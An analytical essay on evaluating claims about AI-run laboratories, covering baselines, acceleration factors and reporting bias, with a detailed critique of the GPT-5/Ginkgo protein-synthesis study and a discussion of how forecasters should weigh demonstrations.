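The team can truthfully report that its system is six times faster or 1.5 times faster, depending on the comparison. If the goal is the same in both comparisons, the sixfold gain is the product of a fourfold gain that any competent statistician could deliver and a 1.5-fold gain from the new system. A laboratory that already uses statistical design would therefore save 20 experiments by switching, rather than 200.

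Counting preparatory trials lowers both figures. If chemists first ran 30 trials to find sensible ranges, and every method used those ranges, then each method's total rises by 30. The factors become 270 ÷ 70, or about 3.9, and 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave out such trials.

Luck can also change the result greatly. If random choice takes a median of 240 experiments, a quarter of random searches will succeed within about 100 and another quarter will need more than 480. A team that runs the random baseline only once has an even chance of getting a factor below 2.5 or above 12, even if its own system always takes 40. Repeating both searches many times solves this problem, but it is expensive in a real laboratory.

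Fewer experiments don't always take less time. If each experiment takes a day and the system needs every result before choosing the next, 40 experiments take 40 days. A chemist who can run 30 samples at once could finish a 60-experiment design in two days.

### What self-driving laboratories have reported

Adesiji and colleagues searched for papers on self-driving laboratories and found 111, of which only 40% reported any direct effort to benchmark performance. Their review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. Acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be higher when the system has more variables to adjust. Enhancement over the baseline usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then declines as the baseline catches up.

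The review lists 33 acceleration factors individually. Sorting them by baseline shows how rarely teams compared their systems with people.

| Baseline | Number of factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Evenly spread conditions | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| A person | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 in both |

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories are "on average six times faster than random sampling". But their median of 6 combines all four baselines, and the median against random sampling alone is 5. The high figures for evenly spread conditions come from only five studies with different targets, so they don't show that spreading experiments evenly is worse than choosing them at random.

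Only one of the two comparisons involving people includes software that learns. In that simulated search for the best temperature, the only variable, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports the other comparison, between a person and random choice.

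The review also describes a more informative comparison with humans, which doesn't report an acceleration factor. Fifty expert chemists and an optimisation program each tried to improve the yield of the same reaction, using results that a laboratory had already measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the program had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments, the program found the best conditions of all, which none of the chemists did. The better choice therefore depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run.

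Only seven of the 33 factors come from physical experiments. Seven more come from computer models, and 19 come from replaying old data, where the software "runs" an experiment by looking up its result or predicting it with a model fitted to the data. Replays are cheap and repeatable, but they leave out breakdowns and often limit the software to conditions already tested. The median also covers only published comparisons, and teams whose systems barely beat the baseline may have left the comparison out.

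### Choosing a fair baseline

Random choice is a useful common reference point because its expected performance depends only on the distribution of good and bad results. It is also easy to beat. *RECOB* (Xie, Wan and Chen, 2026) compared ten methods on 14 tasks built from real chemistry and materials data. Each method had the same ten starting results and 100 further experiments, and the team repeated every task 20 times. Random choice came last, ending on average 20% of the way from the best known result to the worst, compared with 6% for the winner, a form of Bayesian optimisation called HEBO.

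CMA-ES, an evolutionary method from about two decades ago that needs almost no computing time, ended at 8%, which gave it more than four fifths of HEBO's advantage over random choice. A paper that compares a new system only with random choice can't show whether the system's new part added anything beyond what an old method would have achieved.

Rankings also change with the task. In a nanoparticle study on Adesiji and colleagues' list, the program Gryffin needed a tenth as many experiments as random choice, but it came eighth of the ten methods in RECOB. HEBO fell to sixth when Xie and colleagues allowed only conditions that laboratories had measured, though random choice stayed in the bottom three.

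Bayesian optimisation, the standard method in this field, may be a weak baseline for larger problems. *Data-driven Optimization* (Sahinidis, 2026) reports that it solved about 9% of 502 computer test problems within 2,500 evaluations, while a newer algorithm solved 81%. Some of those problems had as many as 300 variables, and few laboratories could run 2,500 experiments. In RECOB, where the budget was closer to a real laboratory's, forms of Bayesian optimisation took the top three places. It is therefore a reasonable baseline for a search with a handful of variables, but a team that adjusts dozens should try other methods too.

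*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving the baseline the same treatment as the new method, and testing random search with two, four or ten times the budget. The larger budgets give a simple measure of the system's advantage. If random search needs four times as many experiments to match the system, the system is about four times as efficient.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, offers a good model for a human baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid them to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task with the same time and computing budget, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. *TasteVal* also included a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat. Readers can use both to see whether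 a system only beats the weak submission or comes close to an expert.

### Testing whether the results matter

A system that chooses good experiments may be relying on prior knowledge rather than learning from its results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with a language model that had to find genes affecting a measured property of cells, choosing 128 genes in each of five rounds. In one version, the model received the true results after each round. In the other, the results were shuffled so that each gene was paired with another gene's result.

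Shuffling the results made almost no difference. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 78.8 relevant genes with true results and 79.4 with shuffled ones. The model's choices were useful, but the feedback did not improve them. Any team that claims a benefit from a closed loop could run the same test on stored data with little effort.

A comparison can be unfair to the AI as well as to the baseline. Gupta and colleagues also report that classical statistical methods consistently beat language models, but for the gene tasks they directly compared those methods with two small open models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores they list separately, scored higher than the classical methods on three of the five datasets.

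Newer systems do better. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, let a language model write code, analyse earlier results and use other tools before each choice. The model beat the best conventional optimiser in four of five fields, including chip design and molecular design, and lost in database tuning. One of its wins was on abstract mathematical functions, where it was not told what the variables meant. Background knowledge can hardly explain that win, so the model was probably learning from results. All the tasks ran on computers, and the budget counted only evaluations of candidates, not the computing used by the model itself.

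### Weak baselines in research on fluid equations

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured how common weak baselines are in another field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard programs solve these equations step by step and can trade accuracy for speed. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article that compared the speed of machine-learning and standard solvers, and judged the comparisons by two rules. The methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation.

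| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Articles that made such a comparison | 82 |
| Claimed that machine learning did better | 76 of 82 (93%) |
| Used a weak baseline, among those claiming a win | 60 of 76 (79%) |
| Used a fair baseline, among those claiming a win | 14 of 76 (18%) |
| Unclear, among those claiming a win | 2 of 76 (3%) |
| Stronger baseline beat machine learning when McGreivy and Hakim redid the comparison | 7 of 10 |

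In one of the ten comparisons they redid, machine learning's advantage shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. In another, a method supposedly two to three times faster was about a thousand times slower than a good standard method.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of reporting bias, meaning that authors publish or emphasise favourable results more than unfavourable ones. In a random sample of articles, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

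A second comparison gives stronger evidence of bias, since authors evidently discussed speed when it favoured them. One popular type of neural network is known to be slower than standard solvers at these problems. Only 5 of the 60 articles that used it (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed a win (80%).

These figures depend on McGreivy and Hakim's own judgment of the baselines, though they counted a comparison as fair when unsure. They mostly redid highly cited articles on simpler equations, so 7 in 10 is not an estimate for the whole field. Their search ended in April 2023, and the 79% figure may not hold for papers on AI-run laboratories.

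The rule about equal accuracy does apply to laboratories, however. Berkeley Lab contrasted A-Lab's daily output with the months a person might need for one material. In those months, a chemist usually purifies the product and confirms its structure, to a standard that many of A-Lab's samples did not meet. A fair comparison would time both until they had equally good evidence of what they had made.

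### Surveys closer to laboratory AI

No survey appears to have graded the baselines in papers on AI-run laboratories as McGreivy and Hakim did for fluid equations. Adesiji and colleagues recorded which baselines teams used but did not rerun the comparisons with stronger ones. Some areas have few comparisons to grade. *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media* cites studies in which Bayesian optimisation needed significantly fewer experiments than classical statistical design, but says direct comparisons of methods for growing cells remain rare.

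The closest recent counterpart is Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. For each task, they asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, to build a reasonable alternative without pretrained models or specialised processors. They then calculated how much of the published method's gain it recovered:

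$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{alternative} - \text{trivial}}{\text{published} - \text{trivial}}$$

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If that rule scores 50%, the published method 90% and the alternative 88%, the alternative achieves 38 points of the published method's 40-point gain over the trivial score, or 95%. The median share across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and in 12 tasks the alternative matched or beat the published method.

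This is strong evidence that simple programs can compete with many celebrated methods, although "simple" is a loose term here, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural network library. The model also had access to the published score for most tasks, though not to the test answers. It recovered less than half of the gain on six tasks, all of which involved raw sequences or molecular structures rather than tables of numbers. The sample includes only studies with public data, and none of the tasks required the system to choose and run physical experiments.

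*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) finds that many papers written by AI agents compare their methods mainly with ones that are older or easier to beat. One agent's paper closely resembled an earlier study but did not cite it or compare results with it. A missing baseline can therefore also be a sign that the idea is not new.

Elaborate AI scientists also need to be compared with simple baselines. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) examines systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, building on the best so far. One of its baselines asks the model for many separate solutions and keeps the best. If this works as well as the full system, the system's results are due to the model and the number of tries, not to the added procedure.

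### Why simple tasks are still useful

An easy task lets engineers test one part of a laboratory at a time. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) proposes that laboratories mix colours to match a target. The materials are cheap and the right answer is known, although the mixtures have no value as discoveries. If the result is wrong, the fault probably lies in the pumps, the camera or the software rather than in unknown chemistry. If a laboratory failed to make a difficult new compound, any of these could be the cause.

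Shared tasks also allow comparisons between laboratories, which are almost impossible when every team picks its own problem. This defence of shared tasks is weaker if everyone tunes their systems to a few familiar problems. Seven of the 33 acceleration factors in Adesiji and colleagues' list concern the toughness of small structures, most or all with the same basic design, so they provide less independent evidence than results for seven different materials would.

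In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues propose shared datasets with hidden test answers, which make such tuning harder. For physical laboratories, an outside group could send each team the same sealed samples and withhold the answers until all the results were in. Xie and colleagues warn that replayed data omit experimental noise and can't replace new laboratory tests. A team could therefore develop its system on a shared simple task, then freeze the software and settings and try a second task chosen by someone else. The second result would show how much of the performance carries over, and the time spent adapting the equipment would show how much work the transfer took.

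## Applying the checks to one paper: GPT-5 and a robotic protein laboratory

The checks work best in a fixed order because some answers depend on others. For example, a cost per gram is meaningless if the product is the wrong protein. OpenAI and Ginkgo's February 2026 study of GPT-5 is a good test case for all of them because it had a numerical goal and a recent human record to beat, and its preprint (a paper released before peer review) is fairly detailed.

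### Ten questions

| Question | Where to look | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the product what the authors state? | Methods; measurements in the supplement | A measurement that would have come out differently for the likeliest alternatives |
| 2. Is it new? | Introduction; reference list | A stated standard of newness and a search that meets it |
| 3. Did the system find it without seeing the answer? | Prompts; the model's release date; files and tools supplied | A dated list of everything the system could read |
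| 4. Who did each step? | Methods; author contributions | A stage table and a count of interventions |
| 5. How many attempts were there? | Supplement; code repository; totals in different parts of the paper | Every attempt, including designs that people or software rejected before the run |
| 6. Does it work beyond the test case? | Follow-up tests; stated limits | A second task that somebody chose in advance |
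| 7. Is the comparison fair? | Footnotes to the main results table | A strong existing method, run side by side on the same equipment |
| 8. What caused the improvement? | The timeline of the run | Repeats that change one thing at a time |
| 9. Has anyone else repeated it? | Later papers; competing interests | A repeat by people with no stake in the claim |
| 10. Is it useful? | Discussion; later use by others | A measured benefit, with all the main costs included |

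It helps to read the methods and supplement first, then the author contributions and the footnotes to the results tables, and the abstract and press release last. Someone who starts with the abstract tends to read everything else as support for it. The author contributions often list human tasks that the abstract leaves out, because people want credit for their work.

If an answer is missing from the paper, a reader can check the code repository and write to the authors. If that fails, the reader can record "not reported" without assuming the best or the worst. Claims that depend on the missing answer then remain undecided, but the others are unaffected. "Not shown" means that the paper gives enough information to tell that the evidence is too weak, or that nobody ran the necessary test.

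### The experiment

In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers break open bacteria and keep the extract, called lysate, which contains the machinery for making protein. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want and other ingredients, called reagents. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a search for the mixture with the lowest ingredient cost per gram of protein. The test protein, sfGFP, glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the brightness.

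Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) set the record to beat in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, which they had posted as a preprint in August 2025. Meagan Olsen, a PhD student at Northwestern University, tested 1,231 mixtures over four months, according to Nature's *Will self-driving robot labs replace biologists*.

GPT-5 worked in six rounds over six months. In each round it designed plates of tiny reactions, usually with 78 mixtures per plate and four copies of each. A program checked the designs, Ginkgo's robots in Boston ran them, and the results went back to GPT-5. The best mixture made sfGFP for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for Olsen's mixture, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

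| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Shown | The protein glows, and every plate included purified samples of it for calibration |
| 2. Newness | Partly shown | The best mixtures differ from Olsen's, but the team describe no wider search of older recipes |
| 3. Independence | Not shown | GPT-5 had Olsen's preprint before it beat her record |
| 4. Who did the work | Partly shown | GPT-5 designed the plates and robots ran them, but the team give no count of interventions |
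| 5. Attempts | Partly shown | The team give counts for each round, but their totals conflict and they don't say how many designs failed the check |
| 6. Generality | Not shown | One of the best mixtures made visible amounts of six out of 12 other proteins, with no cost comparison |
| 7. Fair comparison | Partly shown | The benchmark was strong, but the team report no side-by-side run |
| 8. Cause | Not shown | Several things changed at once |
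| 9. Outside repeat | Not reported | All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies |
| 10. Usefulness | Partly shown | Ginkgo sells an improved mixture, but the cost covers ingredients only, not robots or labour |

### How fair the comparison was

Olsen's recipe was a demanding benchmark because its reagents cost much less than those in the older recipes her group had tested. Smith and colleagues also used her ingredient prices where she had listed them, so they could not create a saving on those ingredients by finding a cheaper supplier.

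However, they took the yield of her recipe from her paper and don't report running it themselves. Yields can vary between laboratories. When Olsen and colleagues compared nine older recipes, they remade them all "to fairly compare" the ingredients. One recipe with a published yield of 4.0 grams per litre gave 1.01, while another rose from 0.7 to 1.11. Their own recipe was more consistent, with yields within about 9% of each other at three sites. Ginkgo's 27% gain is well outside that range, so the improvement is probably real, but a direct test would be stronger evidence.

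Much of the apparent gap between two recipes can also depend on the reaction vessel. People measured the $422 result by hand, in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the roughly 0.25 that Smith and colleagues estimated for Olsen's mixture from one of her graphs. Another of GPT-5's mixtures averaged 0.72 grams per litre in plates, but with a standard deviation of 0.38. These reactions also work better with more oxygen. Olsen's recipe made 3.7 grams per litre in a small reactor with extra oxygen, or about $453 a gram at her price per litre, excluding the cost of the oxygen and the reactor.

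### Where the saving came from

The cost per gram has two parts:

$$\text{cost per gram}=\frac{\text{ingredient cost per litre}}{\text{grams of protein per litre}}$$

Olsen's recipe costs $1,676 per litre and yields 2.4 grams per litre, which is $698 a gram. For GPT-5's best mixture, the published cost and yield imply about $1,283 ÷ 3.04, or $422 a gram. Reagents account for $143 of Olsen's cost per litre and about $79 of GPT-5's. Lysate and DNA together account for the rest, $1,533 for Olsen's recipe and $1,204 for GPT-5's. We can use these figures to divide up the saving of $276 a gram.

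| Source of the saving | Dollars per gram | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Less lysate and DNA in each litre | 108–137 | 39–50% |
| Cheaper reagents | 21–27 | 8–10% |
| More protein from each litre | 113–147 | 41–53% |

The figures are ranges because they depend on the order of the calculation. Saving a dollar per litre lowers the cost per gram by more when the yield is low.

GPT-5 apparently did not choose the amounts of lysate and DNA. According to the methods section, these amounts were the same in every reaction unless otherwise noted, and both were lower than Olsen's. So a large part of the 40% reduction probably came from a decision people made when setting up the experiment. GPT-5 may deserve some indirect credit for that part, since using less lysate can reduce the yield and GPT-5's mixtures kept the yield high.

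The higher yield is harder to attribute, because the team kept changing the conditions of the search.

| Round | Mixtures | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no data; staff adjusted reagents to reduce scatter in the results | A starting point |
| 1 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 3,586 | Some extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
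| 3 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate; internet access and data tools; Olsen's preprint; fuller data | A jump in both, with many mixtures beating Olsen's in plates |
| 4 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 7,809 | Grading of GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that experts wrote | Similar cost, higher yield |

Rounds 1 and 4 are the best evidence that GPT-5 learned from its results, because little else seems to have changed. But a much simpler search program might have improved too. The team could have tested whether GPT-5 was learning by giving it shuffled results, as Gupta and colleagues did in their search for genes.

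Smith and colleagues attribute the jump in round 3 to all the changes together, and the published figures don't show how much each one contributed. They could have separated the effect of the materials by running the best mixtures from rounds 2 and 3 with both the old and the new DNA and lysate. They could have measured the contribution of Olsen's preprint by running round 3 twice, with and without it.

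Before it had access to Olsen's work, GPT-5 suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, a change that had been central to her savings. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after she posted her preprint, so the model almost certainly hadn't been trained on it. Buntz considered the suggestion some of the strongest evidence that the model was doing more than a sophisticated search. But three of the nine older recipes in Olsen's comparison already used those precursors, so GPT-5 could have learned the idea from earlier papers. That would make the suggestion a sensible use of existing knowledge rather than a new insight.

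The number of experiments is another possible explanation. GPT-5 tried 29,527 mixtures by the preprint's count, about 24 times as many as Olsen. The team didn't give the same robots to human experts or to a standard optimisation program, so the study offers no acceleration factor for GPT-5 itself. Even Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, seems to give the robots much of the credit. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* summarises his view that the system won "not by being smarter than scientists" but by running experiments around the clock.

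### What people did

In the abstract, Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as "largely limited to" preparing, loading and unloading materials. According to the rest of the preprint, people also chose the problem, wrote the robots' programs and built the software that checked GPT-5's designs. The author contributions list eight people as handling materials during the runs and six as monitoring the laboratory remotely.

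Staff changed the course of the search in several other ways. They reformulated reagents after GPT-5's notes drew attention to inconsistent results. They bought the ingredients it suggested when they could, and they improved the DNA and lysate. They selected promising mixtures for further tests and ran the tube experiments by hand. GPT-5 still did most of the detailed design, a large job. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* fairly describes the process as "not purely autonomous".

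The number of attempts is also uncertain. The counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures on 480 plates. Elsewhere, Smith and colleagues give totals of 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates and 36,000 on more than 580. OpenAI used the largest figure in its announcement. The extra plates may include follow-up tests, but Smith and colleagues don't explain the difference in the main text.

Smith and colleagues report that only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, but this count excludes designs that failed an automatic check. They had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed in each round because some failed the check, and they don't state how many failed. Accounts of one flawed plate may conflict. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 once specified a negative amount of water, and that staff noticed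 and ran the experiment anyway at a larger volume. Smith and colleagues describe a similar plate that exceeded its volume limit, but write that they discovered the flaw after the run.

### Outside reactions and a rematch

Michael Jewett of Stanford University, who leads the group behind Olsen's recipe, told *Scientific American* that the result was "a pretty big deal". But he told *Nature*, as Buntz reports, that GPT-5's recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was hard to know how much his group's work had helped. Other scientists, according to *Nature*'s *Daily briefing*, doubted that such systems would be useful for experiments that lack a clear measure of progress.

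OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the team had demonstrated the saving with one protein and one cell-free system, and that the results might depend on oxygen and the shape of the vessel. By contrast, Olsen and colleagues made more than 20 proteins with their recipe and checked that some of them worked.

Jewett's objections led to a follow-up contest. 张 reports in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制* that Jewett asked who would design the better recipe if both people and AI agents could use robots. Ginkgo planned a contest between him and OpenAI's agents, then opened it to any scientist shortly before the first round was due in September 2026. Under the new plan, the contest would run from mid-October to the end of the year. Teams would submit recipes for three proteins, starting with sfGFP, and Ginkgo's robots would test all the recipes.

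This design removes the difference in equipment and includes harder proteins, so it could answer two of the main criticisms. But it may not compare people with AI, because the original rules let Jewett use any commercial AI tool. Ginkgo also has a commercial interest in the outcome. No results appeared to be public by early December.

### The headline and a fairer summary

OpenAI's headline was "GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis". The evidence supports this longer version:

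A team at OpenAI and Ginkgo spent six months on experiments that GPT-5 designed and robots mostly ran. They found a mixture that made one fluorescent protein at a calculated ingredient cost 40% below that of a published recipe. People measured this result by hand and compared it with another laboratory's figures. During the project, people had also improved the materials and given GPT-5 the published recipe. It is therefore unknown how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The team has not shown the same saving for other proteins, and no outside group has reported repeating the result.

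GPT-5 did design the mixtures, and the calculated cost fell, but the headline gives the model all the credit and presents a result for one protein as a result for the whole technique.

### The missing records and who asks for them

Researchers have proposed several reporting standards that would cover most of the gaps. *Autonomous Research Agents* includes a reviewer checklist that gives, for each disclosure, the problem it guards against and the minimum evidence required. Lab Manager's *Do AI-driven chemistry labs actually work* describes seven measures that Volk and Abolhasani want in every paper on a self-driving laboratory, including precision, throughput and autonomy. *Return on Experiment* proposes a minimum standard for reporting selection criteria and which resources a study counts.

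| Missing record | What it would settle | Proposal that asks for something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention log | How often people changed the course of the search | *Autonomous Research Agents* asks for a list of the points where people were involved |
| Register of all attempts | Why the totals differ, and how many designs failed the check | *Return on Experiment* asks for selection criteria and resource limits |
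| Raw data for every reaction | How yields changed with each ingredient and each batch of lysate | *Autonomous Research Agents* asks for random seeds or records that others can rerun |
| Search of earlier recipes | Whether the best mixtures, or the ideas behind them, were new | *Autonomous Research Agents* asks authors to name where they searched and have someone independently check a sample |
| Outside repeat | Whether the saving holds in another laboratory | *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* calls for independent replication |

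These are proposals, not journal rules. At *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025), an online workshop with more than 50 participants, people in the field were still asking for clearer benchmarks and stronger reproducibility standards. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites a US National Institute of Standards and Technology programme on standards for modular autonomous laboratories.

Smith and colleagues released part of what an outsider would need. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface* contains the program that checked GPT-5's designs, though its introductory page has no mention of experimental results. An outside comparison should also be fairly cheap, because Olsen's recipe is public and Ginkgo Bioworks sells its AI-improved mixture. Another laboratory could test the two side by side with the same DNA, lysate and tubes.

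## What demonstrations show about the pace of autonomy

Forecasters who want to know when laboratories will run without people usually look for a trend in a series of announcements. That trend can mislead them even if every paper is accurate, because teams mostly publish their successes and each team chooses its own task.

### How accurate papers can give a false trend

The number of announcements depends partly on how many teams are trying. Suppose each team has a one-in-ten chance of a publishable success in a given year. If 20 teams try in 2023 and 100 try in 2026, the number of success papers rises from about two a year to about ten, even though the systems have not improved. The year's best result will probably look more impressive too, since the luckiest of 100 teams usually does better than the luckiest of 20. A team that publishes only its best run creates the same illusion, but here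 failures can go unreported even if every paper is complete, because the 90 unsuccessful teams may have nothing a journal would publish.

A trend is even harder to see because the tasks differ. A-Lab heated powders in 2023, The AI Scientist wrote machine-learning papers in 2024, and GPT-5 designed protein reactions in 2026. Nobody can work out a rate of progress from those three results, because the tasks have no common scale of difficulty.

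News coverage often drops qualifications. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that non-experts with language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* turned this into "almost five times more likely". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the two statements agree only when success is rare. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times their odds would be a 34% chance, which is 3.4 times as likely. If half of them succeeded, it would be 82%, or about 1.6 times as likely. The 4.7 figure also concerns written protocols, only some of which AISI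 checked at the bench. On the laboratory work in the headline, AISI only briefly mentioned unpublished internal studies.

Corrections arrive after people have used the results. The A-Lab team's correction appeared almost 26 months after the original paper. An economics preprint on AI and materials research was withdrawn after only six months, but central bankers, journalists and an AI company had already cited it.

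### A disavowed study of AI and materials research

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". He reported on an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, some of whom had begun to use an AI tool. According to The Decoder, he wrote that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

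These figures appealed to forecasters because they seemed to supply what demonstrations lack: a large comparison inside a working company, covering patents and products as well as laboratory results. *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* cited the paper, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* reports that MIT itself had promoted the work. Google DeepMind's policy essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) links to the paper.

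Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, came to doubt the research and alerted the university. MIT held a confidential review in early February 2025 and made its conclusion public on 16 May. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university stated that it did not trust the origin or soundness of the data, or the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was affecting projections of what AI would do for science. MIT cited student privacy and did not disclose the review's findings, so outsiders do not know exactly what was wrong with the data.

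On 30 April 2025, almost three months after the confidential review, *Quanta Magazine* published *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, which referred to the study. The editors later added a note about MIT's statement. *The Atlantic*, which had interviewed Toner-Rodgers for a podcast, also added a note. It reported that arXiv had since removed the preprint over concerns about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, and that Toner-Rodgers had not replied to a request for comment. People who go back to the article will see such notes, but someone who copied "44%" into a forecast in 2024 would get no warning.

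This was one unusually well-publicised case, so it can't show how well corrections normally spread. A forecaster who relied on the study should now delete its figures. Without them, the effect of AI on materials research is unknown, which is different from finding no effect.

### How much one demonstration should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a demonstration is worth. Suppose that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is generally capable, meaning that it could handle most tasks in its field that an outsider might set. Its developers then publish a demonstration on a task they chose. A capable system would very probably produce such a demonstration, say with a chance of 0.9. But a system that isn't generally capable might also produce one, say with a chance of 0.6, because the developers can choose the task and try many times. If *C* stands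 for "capable" and *D* for the demonstration, then

$$P(C\mid D)=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.6\times 0.8}=\frac{0.18}{0.66}\approx 0.27$$

The demonstration therefore raises the estimate from 20% to only 27%. An outside group could instead register a test in advance, choose the tasks and promise to publish the result, whatever it is. If an incapable system had only a 10% chance of passing that test, a pass would raise the estimate to 69%.

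| What the forecaster learns | Chance if capable | Chance if not capable | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers publish a selected demonstration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The developers try hard and have nothing to show | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| The system passes a pre-registered outside test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| The system fails that test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3% |

Failed attempts to produce a demonstration would be quite informative, since they would lower the estimate from 20% to 6%. But developers rarely announce them, so forecasters mostly see the evidence in the first row.

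Each demonstration multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, while the outside test multiplies them by 9, so five or six demonstrations are worth about as much as one outside test if they are independent. Six demonstrations on similar tasks from the same team are worth much less, because whatever made the first task easy probably made the others easy too.

The same arithmetic applies to retractions. A forecaster who moved from 20% to 27% because of a result that turned out to be worthless should go back to 20%. Going lower would require some evidence that the system can't do the task.

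All these probabilities are assumptions, and the 0.6 affects the estimate most. Some results are so hard to get by luck or by a favourable choice of task that a single demonstration is strong evidence. If an incapable system had only a 0.01 chance of producing the result, however often its developers tried, one demonstration would raise the estimate from 20% to about 96%.

### Why progress may be faster than the papers suggest

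A forecaster who discounts every demonstration can also underestimate the pace of autonomy, because published experiments describe systems that are already out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and published its protein result six months later. By September 2026, outside testers were working with a successor, GPT-6 Astra. Independent tests lag too. Beel and colleagues' 2025 evaluation used a model from 2024. A forecaster who reads "current systems cannot do this" in a new paper should check which models the researchers used.

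Outsiders also can't test everything that companies have. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic excludes protein design and other research-biology abilities from the generally available version of its most capable model. The company has good safety reasons for this, but independent researchers who test that version will underestimate what the model can do.

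Sceptics have repeatedly mistaken temporary weaknesses for lasting limits. On AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models' completion rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In AISI's tests using photographs of laboratory problems, models gave far worse advice than a PhD student until mid-2025, when they outperformed experts for the first time.

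People can also keep citing old limits after they have stopped being true. In December 2025, AISI wrote in a report covering models released up to that October that models struggled to design plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use as tools, from start to finish. A year later, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) still gave this weakness as AISI's finding, and its summary did not say how old the tested models were. By then, newer models had stopped making several mistakes on a related planning task, according to a November 2026 analysis by two research groups.

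These arguments are strong for reading, planning and data analysis, where a laboratory can replace an old model with a new one in a day. They are weaker for physical work, because a better model may choose a better recipe, but the furnace step still takes four hours and the robot arm may still jam.

### Why mathematics moved faster than bench science

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

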